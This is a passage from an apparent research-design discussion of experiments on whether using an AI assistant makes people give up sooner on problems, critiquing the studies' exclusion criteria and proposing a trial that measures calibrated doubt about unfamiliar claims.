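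The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI who was bad at fractions could pass by copying its answers. Counting people who failed an attention check, the researchers removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. For the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, which made the comparison fairer, and the gaps shrank.

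How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect their motivation.

A hedging trial could adapt this test by replacing the fractions with unfamiliar claims. At the end of the two months, participants would judge several claims without the assistant. For each claim, they could open a few sources before giving an answer or choosing "I can't tell". The sources would clearly answer some of the claims but not others. Participants with calibrated doubt would read the sources and choose "I can't tell" only when the sources left the question open, while those who had learned that looking is pointless would choose it without opening any.

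Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes with an AI, so their results do not show whether weeks of use would have a larger effect. The results also suggest that using an assistant can make people give up sooner, however it words its answers. A trial comparing three assistants would not detect this effect if all three caused it equally. Adding a fourth group without an assistant would reveal it, but would require at least 1,570 more people, many of whom might use a different assistant anyway.
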